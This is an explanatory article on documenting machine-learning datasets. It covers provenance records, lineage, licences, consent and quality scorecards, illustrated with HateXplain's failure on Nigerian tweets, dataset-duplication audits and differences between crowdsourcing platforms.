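# Provenance records and quality scorecards for reusing machine-learning datasets and annotation tasks

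## What provenance records and quality scorecards are for

A provenance record documents a dataset's history: its sources, the people who worked on it, the platforms and places where they worked, the dates, the processing and every later change. A quality scorecard is a short table of measurements of the dataset's labels and the conditions under which they were made. Both are for people who want to use data that others collected. Such reuse is common in machine learning because labelling is slow and expensive, and a public dataset can stay in use for years after the project that paid for it ends.

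### A case of reuse

*HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) introduced a benchmark for systems that detect hate speech and can also show which words led to each classification. It contains 20,148 English posts from Twitter and the social network Gab. Three paid workers marked each post as hateful, offensive or normal. Researchers still train new models on it, as in *Bi-Attention HateXplain* (2026).

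Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues (2024) tested these labels on Nigerian tweets in *NaijaHate*. They took XLM-T, a language model already trained on social media posts in many languages, and trained it further on HateXplain. They measured average precision, a score out of 100 that is high when a model ranks hateful posts above the rest. The model scored 84.2 on HateXplain posts held back from training. On two samples of Nigerian tweets, it scored barely better than a random ordering on one and close to zero on the other. They repeated the experiment with three sets of Nigerian labels.

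| Labels used for training | Score on 1,965 tweets, half of them hateful | Score on 29,999 random tweets, 0.16% of them hateful |
|---|---|---|
| HateXplain (mostly US English) | 51.8 | 0.6 |
| HSCodeMix (Nigerian tweets from a protest movement and an election) | 63.7 | 1.9 |
| HERDPhobia (Nigerian tweets, hate against Fulani herdsmen only) | 68.9 | 3.3 |
| NaijaHate (Nigerian tweets, hate of all the common kinds) | 84.5 | 22.5 |
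| None: tweets in random order | about 50 | about 0.16 |

HateXplain has about five times as many posts as the 4,012 tweets in the NaijaHate training set, so a shortage of data does not explain the first row. Using data from the right country is not enough either. HERDPhobia comes from Nigeria, but it was built to study hate against one group, and a model trained on it does poorly on other kinds of hate, such as misogyny.

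A team that had only HateXplain would have seen the score of 84.2 and been satisfied. Tonneau and colleagues also had Nigerian labels to compare with, and they found that the model wrongly rated tweets containing a Hausa greeting as very hateful. The greeting, which means "How are you", contains a word spelled the same as an antisemitic slur in American English. That slur is one of the three content words that HateXplain's workers highlighted most often as grounds for the hateful label.

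Some of the collapse on random tweets has another cause. Hateful posts make up about 31% of the usual English test sets but 0.16% of Nigerian Twitter, and rare posts are hard to find however they are labelled, which is why the score is only 22.5 even with local labels. The change of training data accounts for the difference between 0.6 and 22.5. But that change alters the dialect of the posts, the annotators, the instructions and the platform all at once, so the scores alone can't show how much each contributed. For example, HateXplain took 5,227 of its 5,935 hateful posts from Gab, so its model may have learned how Gab users write as much as how Americans do.

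A puzzled team could learn from Mathew and colleagues that the workers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and that 253 of them did the main work after a trial with 621. The tweets date from January 2019 to June 2020, and a majority vote settled each label. The paper's account of the labelling does not include the country where the workers lived.

That omission matters because people from different countries can label the same post differently. In *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023) had people in Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States label the same 1,580 English posts, with five people per country labelling each post. The majority verdicts of all five countries matched on only 56.2% of the posts. Pairs of countries also agreed less, on average, than pairs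 of randomly mixed groups, so ordinary differences between individuals do not explain the result. The paper's overview of earlier datasets lists the country of HateXplain's workers as not available. It also wrongly gives the platform as CrowdFlower, while HateXplain's makers name a different marketplace.

### The working terms

An *item* is one thing that needs a label, such as a post (as in HateXplain), an image or a pair of words. A *rater* is a person or a model that labels items. The *rater pool* is the group the raters come from, defined by its platform, region and entry conditions. HateXplain's pool consisted of Mechanical Turk workers with at least 5,000 approved jobs and an approval rate of 95%. The trial then removed some of these workers.

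The *annotation task* is everything a rater receives: instructions, label options, interface, order of items and pay. Each complete run of the task is a separate *round*, whether it uses the same raters or new ones. Much of the literature uses "annotator" for rater and "repetition" for round.

Many datasets contain older ones. The part of a provenance record that links a dataset to its ancestors is called its *lineage*. Lineage problems also occur outside social media. In *Biases associated with database structure for COVID-19 detection in X-ray images*, Arias-Garzón, Tabares-Soto and colleagues (2023) examined 19 collections of chest X-rays. They list careless mixing of several datasets among the faults caused by the rush for early results.

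### History, label quality and paperwork

W3C's *PROV-Overview* (2013), an introduction to the web consortium's standards for describing provenance, defines provenance as information about the things, activities and people involved in producing data. People can use this information to "form assessments about its quality, reliability or trustworthiness". Under this definition, a dataset's history is evidence for judging its quality, not a measurement of it. A dataset with an exemplary history may still have labels that no other group of raters would reproduce.

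Finding problems with individual labels requires examining them. For *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025), two researchers with a background in the field reviewed 597 HateXplain test posts on which a new model had disagreed with the dataset's labels. They judged 335 of these cases problematic; some posts labelled "normal", for instance, contained derogatory language about a group. They did not review the other 1,325 test posts, so the quality of those labels is unknown. A record that the labels came from Mechanical Turk and majority votes would not have identified the 335 cases, but a list of doubtful labels does not show whether the instructions, the raters or the posts themselves were at fault.

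A *completeness score* measures a third thing, which is how much of the expected documentation exists. It doesn't measure whether the answers are true or the data is good. *Data Cards* (Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson, 2022) reports that staff documenting datasets at a large technology company tended to copy the finished form of a similar dataset, which led to "identical but inaccurate responses", and wrote "N/A" when they were unsure. A form filled in this way can be complete but useless. The experts in the study could easily name examples of bad documentation but none that were exemplary, and Pushkarna and colleagues concluded that reviewers need criteria for judging documentation separately from the dataset it describes.

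### Four forms of documentation

Data cards are one of four proposals that shaped present practice. Another is *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (2018). In it, Bender and Friedman introduced the idea of describing the people who produced and labelled the text in a language dataset, including their age, gender, native language and training. They were concerned about what they call emergent bias, which arises when people apply a system designed for one context in another, as with HateXplain in Nigeria. For a dataset built from older ones, they ask for the sources' data statements as an appendix.

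In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) designed a form of documentation for datasets of every kind. They borrowed the model from electronics, where each component comes with a sheet of operating characteristics and test results, and wrote questions for each stage of a dataset's life, from motivation to maintenance. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), no registry should admit a training dataset without a datasheet. But Gebru and colleagues say they do not intend datasheets for tracking provenance or versions, or as proof of what a dataset contains.

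*CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) shifted attention to the labelling itself. Its questions cover task wording, choice of raters, platform and pay, analysis of disagreement, and data release. They rest on the claim that raters are not interchangeable. In the same year, data cards added a design for large organisations with many kinds of reader. Pushkarna and colleagues made 22 cards with 12 teams and identified 31 themes. The questions are set at three levels of detail, so a reviewer can read just the overview while an engineer continues to the finer detail.

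All four let creators report some information about label quality. Díaz and colleagues ask how the creators assessed it and whether they analysed patterns of disagreement, and Gebru and colleagues ask about errors and noise. But creators may answer in their own words, and none of the four specifies a fixed set of measurements or calls for repeating the annotation task.

### Why the scorecard belongs inside the record

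In *Collect, Measure, Repeat*, Inel, Draws and Aroyo (2023) object to the habit of collecting labels once and then treating them as settled, even when others reuse them for a different problem years later. The habit is widespread. After a broad search of the literature, they found only a handful of annotation tasks that anyone had repeated.

The other habit is reporting a single figure for *agreement*, which is how far the raters in one round give the same labels, corrected for chance. HateXplain's figure is a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Mathew and colleagues present it as much higher than in other hate speech datasets. NaijaHate's figure is 0.7, but Tonneau and colleagues had four raters strictly follow extensive guidelines, which may account for much of the difference. Inel and colleagues reject using such figures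 to rank datasets, because agreement measures how consistent the raters are with one another, not how good the data are.

Low and high agreement scores are both hard to interpret. A low score may come from a question on which reasonable people differ, unclear guidelines or unsuitable raters. A high score shows that the raters in one round resembled each other, but a different pool might agree equally well on different answers. The majority vote that usually follows can make the problem worse because it discards a correct answer that only a few raters noticed.

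The scorecard has five entries. Three come from a single round of annotation: agreement, the spread of labels on individual items, and an estimate of how many raters the task needs. The other two require a second round. *Stability* is how closely the combined labels of the two rounds match, and *cross-replication reliability* is the chance-corrected agreement between raters from different rounds on the same items.

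Near its end, the paper briefly proposes combining the two documents. Whoever documents a dataset should record its provenance thoroughly, "including quality scorecards", so that a measured problem can be matched to a recorded condition. The paper gives two of its tasks as examples, one in which time had passed between rounds and one in which the raters' region differed.

Suppose somebody reran the HateXplain task with raters in Lagos and their labels agreed poorly with those from the first round. The scorecard would show the low agreement. If the provenance record gave the region of both pools and confirmed that the instructions, pay and platform had stayed the same, region would be the most likely cause. If the instructions had also changed, or nobody had noted whether they had, the low agreement could have several explanations. Without a second round, the scorecard would show only the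 first round's 0.46.

Inel and colleagues prescribe no format for the combined document and leave how to maintain and describe provenance to future work. They also concede that repeated rounds may take too much time and money at full scale, and that it is hard to say how many rounds are enough. To limit the expense, they suggest repeating small pilots before the main collection. This helps someone planning a dataset more than someone who has inherited one, though a person with an inherited dataset can still relabel a sample.

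A dataset's creators first record its provenance while the labelling is under way, because facts such as the raters' country are hard to recover afterwards. Bender and Friedman wrote two data statements after the fact and had to mark some information as unavailable, even though they talked with the people who had made the datasets. The creators then measure the quality of the labels and publish the record with the scorecard inside it. A team that wants to reuse the dataset judges both the record and the scorecard before it trains anything. If the results disappoint, the team looks for a weak measurement, then for a condition in the record that could explain it, and tests that explanation with a small new round of labelling in which only that condition changes.

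## Recording where the data came from and what was done to it

The material in a dataset usually has a history before anyone labels it. Somebody wrote the posts or took the scans, somebody else gathered them, and they may have passed through several datasets before reaching a rater. Dataset creators should record this history separately from the labelling, because later users often keep the material and change everything else.

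In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) measured how often datasets built for one task are used for another. Using Papers With Code, a public catalogue of machine-learning papers, they compared the task each dataset was built for with the task of the papers that used it. The sample covered 960 datasets, 20,747 papers and 133 research communities, each working on one broad task. In the median community, 57.8% of uses involved a dataset built for some other task. The median was 71.9% in computer vision and 27.4% in language processing. In image generation, an extreme case, only 7.49% of papers evaluated models on data built for that task.

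Koch and colleagues do not consider borrowing data a fault in itself. Their figures combine adding new labels to old material with reusing a whole dataset. In both cases, the borrower inherits someone else's choice of material. Reuse is also common within a single field. *Open Datasets in Learning Analytics* (2026) counts 172 open datasets used in 204 papers on educational data, and 116 of those datasets (67.4%) had already appeared elsewhere.

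### Source and selection

The first entry in the record names the website, hospital or archive where the material first appeared, and whoever controls that source. Naming only the dataset from which the creators copied the material is not enough. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) audited 44 collections, containing 1,858 text datasets, that developers use to teach language models to follow instructions. Collections tend to cite only papers, so volunteers had to go through about 500 of them to find out where the text came from. Even then, about 7% of the datasets drew on web pages that their creators had not identified. Without a source entry, a team may test a model on a seemingly different dataset that comes from the same website as its training data, and mistake a good score for independent confirmation.

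The next entry explains how the creators selected the items, including search terms, sampling method and exclusions. Vonderhaar, Procko and Elvira (2026), in *Embedding Provenance in Computer Vision Datasets with JSON-LD*, also ask who set each inclusion or exclusion rule, and when. Without this entry, users can mistake how often a category appears in the dataset for how often it occurs in the world. The usual hate speech test sets, for example, contain a far higher share of hateful posts than Nigerian Twitter does. In medicine, screening programmes scan mostly healthy people, while diagnostic departments scan patients a doctor already suspects are ill, so a dataset that mixes the two has a disease rate that matches neither setting.

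### Two dates

A provenance record needs separate fields for when the content was created and when it was collected. Suppose a team collects forum posts in 2025 that users wrote between 2012 and 2015. If the record gives only 2025, the data looks current, and another team that trains a model on it will probably blame the labels when the model misses recent slang.

Moderators and users delete posts, often the most abusive ones, so a dataset of posts collected long after they were written may contain less abuse than the forum did at the time.

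Existing schemes often have a field for only one of the dates. Vonderhaar and colleagues list a date of collection but no date for the content. In the audit by Mahari and colleagues, the field called "time of collection" holds the date when the creators published their work. The text can't be newer than that date but may be decades older.

### Region and language

The region entry records where the content comes from. The raters' region belongs in the record of the labelling. A language entry can't replace the region entry, because Nigerians and Americans both tweet in English, yet HateXplain's model misclassified a Hausa greeting as a slur.

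Mahari and colleagues scored each country by how many of the audited datasets included the languages its people speak. Many countries in Asia, Africa and South America scored low. Even the better scores in the Global South were misleading, because the text and dialect almost always came from North American or European creators and websites, though the audit could not measure this precisely. A record that lists only "English" doesn't show where the text came from, so a team may assume that its data covers a place from which it has no text.

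### Licence and consent

A licence entry should state which uses are allowed, whether users must credit the source, and whether adapted versions must carry the same licence (a "share-alike" condition).

To find each dataset's licence, Mahari and colleagues gathered every licence reported for it, then looked for one that the creators had given to the data rather than to the accompanying code. If a dataset had several licences, they applied the strictest terms. They compared their results with the labels on three websites where developers look for datasets. By their reading, 432 of the 1,858 datasets allowed only non-commercial or academic use.

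| Website | Datasets with no licence shown (of 1,858) | Restricted datasets shown as open to commercial use (of 432) | Restricted datasets with no licence shown (of 432) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 1,339 (72%) | 58 | 374 |
| Hugging Face | 1,289 (69%) | 122 | 217 |
| Papers With Code | 1,299 (70%) | 7 | 256 |

In the audit's best-known figures, GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers With Code were too permissive in 29%, 27% and 16% of cases, respectively. These include restricted datasets for which the site showed no licence, and datasets with no traceable licence that the site showed as usable. The middle column of the table counts only restricted datasets with a plainly wrong label. More than a quarter of the restricted datasets on Hugging Face had such a label, while the main problem on the other two sites was missing information. Mahari and colleagues think contributors often applied a repository's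 code licence to the data.

The count of 432 depends on the audit's disputed decision to treat OpenAI's terms of use, which forbid using its models' output to develop competing models, as a non-commercial licence. Those terms were the second most common in the audit, at 12.3%, and they may not bind people who did not generate the output. For another 570 datasets, the auditors found no licence. A good record therefore shows whether the creators gave no licence or nobody has checked for one.

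Consent needs its own entry in the record, because a licence comes from whoever claims the copyright, and the people in the data may never have agreed to anything. Koch and colleagues list eight leading face-recognition datasets, including two that their publishers had withdrawn. One of these, MS-Celeb-1M, was withdrawn after a controversy over privacy. But withdrawal does not remove existing copies. *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020) describes a dataset that went offline in June 2019 after press coverage, although people could still download it and its derivatives, and researchers still published work based on them. Without a consent entry, a team holding such a derivative has no way of knowing that the withdrawal also concerns its data.

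The same survey discusses the Pima Indians Diabetes Dataset, which programmers have used thousands of times as a practice exercise. Participants in the original medical research saw no significant fall in obesity or diabetes in their community. A record of what they agreed to would let users judge whether their consent covers a coding exercise.

### Processing steps, versions and checksums

Each filtering, cleaning or merging step needs its own line, in the order the work was done, with the tool, the person, the date and the number of items before and after. A team that deletes identical posts and then converts the text to lower case leaves in duplicates that had differed only in capitalization. If the record mentions both steps but not their order, later users will assume that the duplicates are gone.

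The parent entry lists every dataset the creators took material from, with its version. If a dataset is missing, readers also cannot trace the sources it was built from.

A version number identifies the release. *First Impressions V2*, according to *AI Competitions and Benchmarks* (2024), has the same audio and video as its predecessor but additional labels, so two teams that cite only "First Impressions" may be comparing results from different versions. The version entry can also note that a dataset has been retired, as Tiny Images was because of derogatory categories and offensive pictures. The Boston house prices dataset remains public so that researchers can reproduce old results and study social bias, but its use for anything else is discouraged.

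A checksum is a short code that a program calculates from a file's contents. Changing a single character produces a different code, so a user can confirm that a downloaded file is the one in the record and has not been damaged or replaced.

Records can go missing. Vonderhaar and colleagues argue that this happens because people store them apart from the data, and they propose writing the record into each image file. This keeps the two together but doesn't ensure that the record is accurate. For example, in their demonstration, the record inside a computer-generated picture of two dogs lists the image's name as "image_of_person".

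### Lineage over three generations

An invented example shows how problems pass from one dataset to the next.

| Dataset | Contents | Licence shown |
|---|---|---|
| Alder (first generation) | 10,000 forum posts | Non-commercial use only |
| Birch (second generation) | 6,000 of Alder's posts, filtered for length and converted to lower case | MIT, a permissive software licence copied from Birch's code |
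| Cedar (second generation) | 5,000 of Alder's posts, unaltered, and 3,000 new ones | None |
| Dogwood (third generation) | All of Birch and all of Cedar | MIT |

Dogwood's creators correctly list Birch and Cedar as its parents, but Birch's and Cedar's creators never mentioned taking posts from Alder. Dogwood has 14,000 posts but only 11,000 different ones, because 3,000 of Alder's posts arrived through both parents. A search for identical text won't find the duplicates, because Birch's copies are in lower case.

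If a team sets aside a random tenth of Dogwood for testing, on average about 540 of the 1,400 test posts will have a duplicate in the training data, so the score will partly measure memorization. If Cedar's creators had also relabelled the posts, some duplicates would have contradictory labels.

Licence information is lost in the same way. Of the 11,000 different posts, 8,000 come from Alder, whose licence forbids commercial use, but a company that checks Dogwood's download page sees only the MIT licence. This can happen without bad faith. Birch's publisher confused code with data, Cedar's left a field blank, and Dogwood's relied on the only licence it could see.

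A few more lines in Birch's record would have helped:

| Entry | What Birch's creators should have written |
|---|---|
| Parent | Alder, version 1.0, with the checksum of the file they used |
| Extent of reuse | Subset: 6,000 of 10,000 posts |
| Changes, in order | Removed posts of fewer than five words; converted text to lower case |
| Identifiers | Kept Alder's number for each post |
| Licence of parent | Non-commercial use only |

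If Cedar provided similar lines, Dogwood's creators could trace each parent dataset back to material that came from no earlier dataset. They would find Alder twice, match the post numbers and delete 3,000 copies. They would also see the non-commercial licence on both routes and could apply the strictest terms they found.

That rule does not work when two parent datasets have share-alike licences that require different terms for the merged collection, because no single licence satisfies both. About three in ten of the licences in the 2023 audit had share-alike clauses, and Mahari and colleagues report that people who repackage data often replace those clauses with other terms.

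### What later audits found

Li, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Roots*, followed such routes for 83 popular datasets used to refine language models after their main training. Their system uses language models to read each dataset's web page, papers and code repository and extract its sources with the supporting evidence, then repeats this for every source. It rejects any supposed source that is newer than the dataset derived from it and sends doubtful links to human experts. Tracing the 83 datasets produced a network of 430 datasets with 971 links between them.

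Duplication exceeded 1% in 17 of the 83 datasets. It was highest in open-instruct-v1, at 46.48%, because a dataset called self_instruct had entered it by more than one route. Li and colleagues counted only exact matches, so counting altered copies like Birch's would raise these rates.

Test questions had spread in the same way, and 19 datasets contained some. Caco-1.3M, a dataset for mathematical reasoning, included 37.95% of the questions in Omni-Math, a test of mathematical ability. A model trained on Caco-1.3M could therefore do well on Omni-Math by remembering answers. The questions came from the sources that Caco-1.3M's creators used, not from Omni-Math directly.

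Checking only a dataset's immediate parents finds little of this. *OpenDataArena* (2025) includes a collection, mainly for maths and code, that cites 19 sources directly but has 435 when the sources of those sources are traced as well. Checking the licences of only those 19 would cover less than 5% of the total. Both audits also found heavy reliance on one maths dataset, hendrycks_math, with 16 reuses in *OpenDataArena* and 19 in Li and colleagues' network. An error in hendrycks_math could reach every dataset derived from it.

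Li and colleagues examined lineage, not licences, so their work does not update the 2023 licence figures. They also relied on written descriptions, so they could not identify parent datasets that those descriptions left out.

### Overlap among medical scans

Kirchhoff, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Collections*, gathered 564,885 three-dimensional medical scans from 1,034 public datasets and compared the scans themselves to find copies. Checksums find only identical files, and medical teams routinely convert, crop or rescale scans before republishing them. Kirchhoff and colleagues therefore used a perceptual hash, a code that is nearly the same for images that look alike. Their program shrinks each scan to a grid of 16 × 16 × 16 cells and records whether each cell is brighter than the median, which gives a code of 4,096 ones and zeros. It flags two scans as duplicates if their codes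 differ in at most 100 places.

The program found 56,051 duplicate pairs. Adjusting the method for particular datasets and tracing overlaps by hand brought the total to 118,487 pairs. Deleting the extra copies would remove 40,635 scans, or 7.2% of the collection.

That percentage understates how much the datasets overlap. The team counted the 782 datasets from OpenNeuro, a repository of brain scans, as one, which left 253. Of these, 136 shared scans with at least one other, and 107 formed a single connected group. Some scans had taken the same path as Alder's posts. The liver scans in a dataset called LiTS are also in AbdomenCT-1K and CT-ORG, and AbdomenAtlas 1.1 includes both of those. Anyone who trains a model on AbdomenAtlas and tests it on LiTS may therefore be testing it on scans from its training data.

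The total is a minimum because the program missed some duplicates. The team inspected 1,000 of the pairs it had flagged, and 989 were real duplicates. They also inspected 4,000 unflagged pairs, each a scan and its closest match, and found another 974. These include different reconstructions or contrast phases of the same scan, which carry similar risks in testing although they are not strictly copies. In a separate experiment with 883 scans, the program missed more than 91% of the copies after two voxels (the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels) were cropped from every side.

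Because searching can't find everything, Kirchhoff and colleagues designed a short form called MAP (Metadata for Aggregation and Provenance). For each source dataset, the compiler of a collection enters its name and identifier, how much of it they reused (all, a subset, part or unknown) and its relationship to the new collection. Other fields cover duplicate checks, known overlaps and processing steps. An overlap between two datasets can be marked as none, suspected, confirmed or unknown, so a compiler who hasn't checked can say so instead of leaving a blank that looks like a "no". MAP covers the lineage part of a provenance record and needs the other entries beside it, since it has no dedicated fields for the date of the scans, the patients' country or their consent.

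Kirchhoff and colleagues stress that filling in the form does not detect duplicates or reconstruct a lost history. A match between two scans is evidence that their datasets overlap, but it does not show which dataset copied the other or what happened in between. When a hospital or research group publishes new scans, only its staff can supply the facts for the profile. If somebody later combines datasets that already have profiles, software can point out a shared source before the merge.

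The unique number given to each image in standard hospital files would be the best evidence of a copy. But many public datasets use formats without such numbers, and teams often delete or change the numbers when they remove patients' details. Kirchhoff and colleagues recommend keeping the original identifiers wherever possible, even after converting the files. MAP does not yet track individual cases, but if it did, the identifiers could also help a compiler find a patient's scans when that patient asks to have them deleted.

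## Recording the platform, region and dates of the labelling

Once the items are ready, somebody has to label them. Who answers depends on where the task appears, who may take it, when it runs and what it pays, and different people may give different labels. These facts belong to a single round, so a dataset labelled twice needs two sets of entries, even if its creators meant the rounds to be identical. The entries for an invented round might look like this:

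| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Platform and vendor | Prolific, with no vendor in between |
| Entry conditions | Account registered in South Africa; approval rate of at least 98%; at least 100 past tasks; fluent English by the rater's own statement |
| Actual location | 212 raters connected from South Africa, 9 from elsewhere and 4 through remote desktops; creators removed the last 13 |
| Dates and hours | 2 to 11 March 2026, 09:00 to 17:00 Johannesburg time; a time stored with every label |
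| Returning raters | Nobody could take the task twice; 31 raters had also taken the pilot in January |
| Pay | £0.90 for 20 posts, or about £9 an hour at the median time of 6 minutes; no bonus; 6 submissions rejected without pay |

Ramírez, Sayin and colleagues (2021), in *On the State of Reporting in Crowdsourcing Experiments*, recommend recording most of these facts. Their checklist draws on 171 published papers and interviews with ten specialists. They wrote it for experiments, but they expect labelling projects to share most of the same reporting problems.

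### Platforms and the vendors behind them

A platform's name may not be enough to identify the rater pool. Figure Eight, a labelling marketplace formerly named CrowdFlower and later bought by Appen, got many of its workers through other websites, known as channels. *Novel Methods for Designing Tasks in Crowdsourcing* (Qarout, 2019) analysed data from more than 130 Figure Eight tasks and surveyed 60 workers from each of the five busiest channels. More than 90% of the Venezuelan workers came through NeoBux, a site that pays people to click on advertisements, while Americans most often came through a rewards site called InstaGC. In three channels over 70% of the surveyed workers were men, and in the other two over 60% were women.

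The channels also kept different shares of the pay. Workers who used Figure Eight's own site received all of it. NeoBux kept about 20%, ClixSense and InstaGC about 30%, and Swagbucks about 60%. The customer screen showed the wrong amounts, so a dataset's creators could in good faith record a payment that few of their raters received. The record should name every company between the creators and the raters, and give the amount that reached the raters. Creators who hire a labelling company should ask for these facts before the work begins.

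Qarout, Checco and colleagues (2019), in *Platform-Related Factors in Repeatability and Reproducibility of Crowdsourcing Tasks*, tested whether the platform affects the labels when the task stays the same. Workers on Mechanical Turk and Figure Eight sorted tweets about disasters into nine categories, classified fashion items, or judged documents against a search topic. Workers on both platforms saw the same page for each task. Each task ran once a week for five weeks, on the same day and at the same hour on both platforms, with 150 new workers per platform each time. The researchers compared the answers with existing reference labels.

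| Task | Accuracy, Mechanical Turk | Accuracy, Figure Eight | Hours to fill a round, Mechanical Turk | Hours to fill a round, Figure Eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 75% | 65% | 73 | 5 |
| Fashion items | 66% | 64% | 30 | 24 |
| Documents | 71% | 68% | 160 | 54 |

These are averages over the five weeks. After correction for the number of tests, only the ten-point difference on tweets was statistically significant. Individual Mechanical Turk workers also finished the tweets faster, in about four and a half minutes compared with six, but recruiting 150 workers took far longer on that platform.

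Repeating a task on the same platform made no significant difference. Accuracy on the tweets stayed between 73% and 76% on Mechanical Turk and between 63% and 67% on Figure Eight. The fashion task varied more, with weekly averages on Mechanical Turk from 58% to 71%, so a single run could have given an unusually high or low result. Steady accuracy also doesn't guarantee the same labels, because two rounds can each get three-quarters of the tweets right but make their mistakes on different tweets.

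### Pay, bonuses and rejection

Qarout suspected that the terms of payment explained the difference on tweets. Figure Eight paid workers however badly they did, and workers could see that the task had no quality checks. On Mechanical Turk, the customer could reject poor work and refuse to pay for it. Qarout therefore repeated all three tasks with the same terms on both platforms, promising not to reject anyone's work and to pay a bonus to anyone who reached 80% accuracy.

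Accuracy on the tweets was now 76% on Mechanical Turk and 73% on Figure Eight, and the platforms no longer differed significantly on any task. A round of tweets on Mechanical Turk took about three hours to fill, down from three days. Qarout concludes that the possible bonus made Figure Eight's workers more careful, and that the threat of rejection had driven Mechanical Turk's workers away without improving their labels. But the promise and the bonus were introduced together, so the experiment can't fully separate their effects. Qarout also notes that finding no significant difference is weaker evidence of equivalence than a test designed to show it.

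An hourly rate alone would not have shown any of this, so the pay entry should also include bonuses, the rules for rejecting work and the number of submissions rejected.

Even basic details such as the number of items and the pay can get lost. *Investigating Stability and Reliability of Crowdsourcing Output* (Qarout, Checco and Bontcheva, 2018) reports the first tweet results, with the same accuracy and timing figures as the later account. It describes the task as 20 tweets for $0.15, or about $2 an hour at the speed of the Mechanical Turk workers, while the later account describes ten items and pay of $8 an hour. Anyone repeating the task would have to ask which description is right.

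### Entry conditions and actual location

Entry conditions describe the people the creators tried to recruit. A minimum number of past tasks excludes beginners, and a language requirement may require only a ticked box. One specialist whom Ramírez and colleagues interviewed distrusted personal details that workers give in the task, because some people enjoy making them up. The record should state whether the platform checked each condition or the rater only declared it.

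A rater's country needs particular care because the country where they registered, the country they say they live in and the place they connect from may all differ. Labels can differ by country, so a false entry will mislead anyone investigating the labels.

Naderi and Cutler (2025), in *Ensuring Reliable Participation in Subjective Video Quality Tests Across Platforms*, measured how often workers use remote desktops, which can disguise their location. With a remote desktop, a person can operate a computer in another country, and the platform can detect only that computer. Web browsers often switch to simpler graphics during such sessions, and a web page can detect the change. Over six months, this check detected remote desktop use at least once among 68% of 1,834 Mechanical Turk workers who were supposedly in the United States. In a similar study of 3,180 people on Prolific, a platform aimed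 at academic researchers, the figure was 3%. Not everyone who uses a remote desktop is abroad, and a user can defeat the check by changing a setting, so the record should include the detection method along with the result.

In this case, workers compared damaged videos with the originals, and the remote desktop connection also altered the videos by compressing them again. Remote users' ratings differed significantly from other workers' at six of seven levels of blurring and five of nine levels of freezing, in which the picture sticks for several frames. They did not notice even severe freezing.

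### Agreement on average, disagreement on one category

Naderi and Cutler then repeated their rating test five times on each platform, with a different group of people each time. On Mechanical Turk, they admitted only workers whom they had never caught using a remote desktop, which left about 21 people per run. Prolific supplied about 157 people per run under similar conditions: residence in the United States, 98% approval and at least 500 past submissions.

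The platforms' scores for individual clips agreed closely, with an average correlation of 0.942, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Repeated tests on the same platform correlated only slightly more strongly, at 0.97 on Mechanical Turk and 0.95 on Prolific. However, Prolific's raters gave significantly lower scores to videos that froze.

Naderi and Cutler do not settle on a cause. Remote-desktop users had also been lenient about freezing, so perhaps the screening on Mechanical Turk missed some of them. Individual habits may also have affected the results more in a group of 21 people than in a group of 157.

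An overall figure can hide a difference of this kind. Freezing accounted for only nine of the 72 kinds and levels of damage in Naderi and Cutler's videos. Suppose that two platforms label 1,000 posts, 60 of them sarcastic. If their labels match on 930 of the ordinary posts and 20 of the sarcastic ones, they agree on 95% of the dataset but only a third of the sarcastic posts. The 95% figure would badly mislead a team that wants to detect sarcastic abuse. Creators who use more than one platform should therefore store the platform with each label, so that others can compare the platforms category by category.

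### Dates, hours and returning raters

Ramírez and colleagues recommend recording the hours of labelling as well as the dates, because the people active on a global platform change during the day. If a task opens at nine in the morning in London and fills up by noon, most Americans will never see it. The record must also include the time zone.

Returning raters are another source of change. One specialist described running two versions of a task at one o'clock on consecutive days. Some people from the first day may return with practice and expectations that newcomers lack. When a task is repeated, they may also remember their earlier answers, which makes the labels look more repeatable than they would be with new raters. To prevent this, Qarout blocked the account of everyone who had already taken part. Blocking does not catch somebody who has accounts on two platforms, so the reliability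 of a "no returning raters" claim depends on how it was checked.

Over longer periods, raters' circumstances also change. In *It's About Time*, Christoforou, Barlas and Otterbacher (2021) repeated a December 2018 task in May and June 2020, during the pandemic and the protests over racism in the United States. Workers registered in the United States saw passport-style photographs of 597 people and described each person with ten tags of one or two words. Both rounds used the same instructions and collected three sets of tags per photograph, or more than 17,000 usable tags.

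Tags about being overweight appeared on 43 photographs in 2018 and 77 in 2020. Tags about symptoms or general health, which the researchers had expected to rise in a pandemic, did not change significantly. Workers mentioned race about as often overall in both rounds, but in 2020 they mentioned it more often for Black people and less often for White and Latino people. When describing skin, they also used "white", "black" and "brown" more often relative to "pale" and "dark" than they had in 2018.

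Christoforou and colleagues suggest that the news was on workers' minds, but don't claim to have proved it. Lockdowns probably brought new people to the platform, and Figure Eight had become part of Appen between the rounds. Two dates are also too few to distinguish a sudden effect of 2020 from a slow drift. Still, given this study, Qarout's five weeks of steady results are poor evidence that labels will stay the same for 18 months, especially when raters choose their own words.

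A system trained on the 2020 tags might mention race more readily when describing a Black person. Someone who noticed this could suspect the labelling period as the cause only if the record included the dates.

### When a "human" label may come from a machine

The labelling date also matters because, since OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, any rater has been able to paste a task into a chatbot and submit the reply. Earlier labels, such as HateXplain's, are very unlikely to have come from a chatbot. For later labels, the risk depends heavily on the platform and the task.

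Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same five-minute survey on two platforms in July and August 2025. All participants had to live in the United States and have an approval rate above 98%. The survey page recorded typing, copying and pasting. Xu and Malkin suspected AI use if someone copied a question and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, pasted text as many times as there were open questions, or admitted using AI. These rules flagged 8% of 50 people on Prolific and 83.7% of 49 on Mechanical Turk. Xu and Malkin could not confirm individual cases, and some people may have pasted answers they had written themselves. Even so, a gap this wide shows that the same approval threshold can admit very different groups.

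About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants also had closely related network addresses, so some of them may have been working together. Nobody on Prolific had closely related addresses.

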